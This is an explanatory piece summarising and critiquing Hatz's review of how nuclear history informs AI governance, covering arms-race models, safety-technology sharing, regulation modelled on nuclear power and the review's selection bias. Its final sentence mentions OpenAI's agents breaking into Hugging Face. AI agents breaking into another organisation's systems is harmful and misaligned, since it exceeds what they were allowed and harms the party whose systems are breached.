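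Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, even though few nuclear policies would transfer directly to AI. It supplies theories about rivalry, examples of what to avoid, and precedents that make bold proposals easier to discuss. Hatz reviewed work by Stafford and colleagues that combined models of arms races with models of companies racing for a patent. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a company to release an immature system sooner, and closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Hatz also reviewed Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, which found that complex technology was harder to share because each side risked revealing secrets.

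Nuclear power is a better comparison than the bomb for domestic rules on AI. Private companies run many power stations, the product is useful, and an accident can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Some of the works suggest that AI developers should have to show that risks stay below a preset limit, or that the law should settle who pays for a catastrophe before one happens. Nuclear regulators have long experience with both. But they understand reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model, so an AI developer would find it much harder to show that it had met such a limit.

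Hatz adds that differences between the two technologies can also be instructive, for example by showing why inspections designed for uranium would fail for software. That is true, but if similarities and differences both count in favour of the comparison, nothing could count against it. So lessons from nuclear history should also be supported by evidence about AI. For instance, Stafford and colleagues' claim about close rivals would be more convincing if companies were found to cut safety testing when a competitor was about to release a similar model.

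Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without making recommendations for AI, so the 43 in the review probably include a larger share of writers who found it useful than a random sample would. The most relevant part of nuclear history may also change. Early studies concentrated on the 1940s, and more recent ones often look at treaties and regulation. Hatz warns that the best comparison might change faster than researchers can study it. The review dates from August 2025, eleven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
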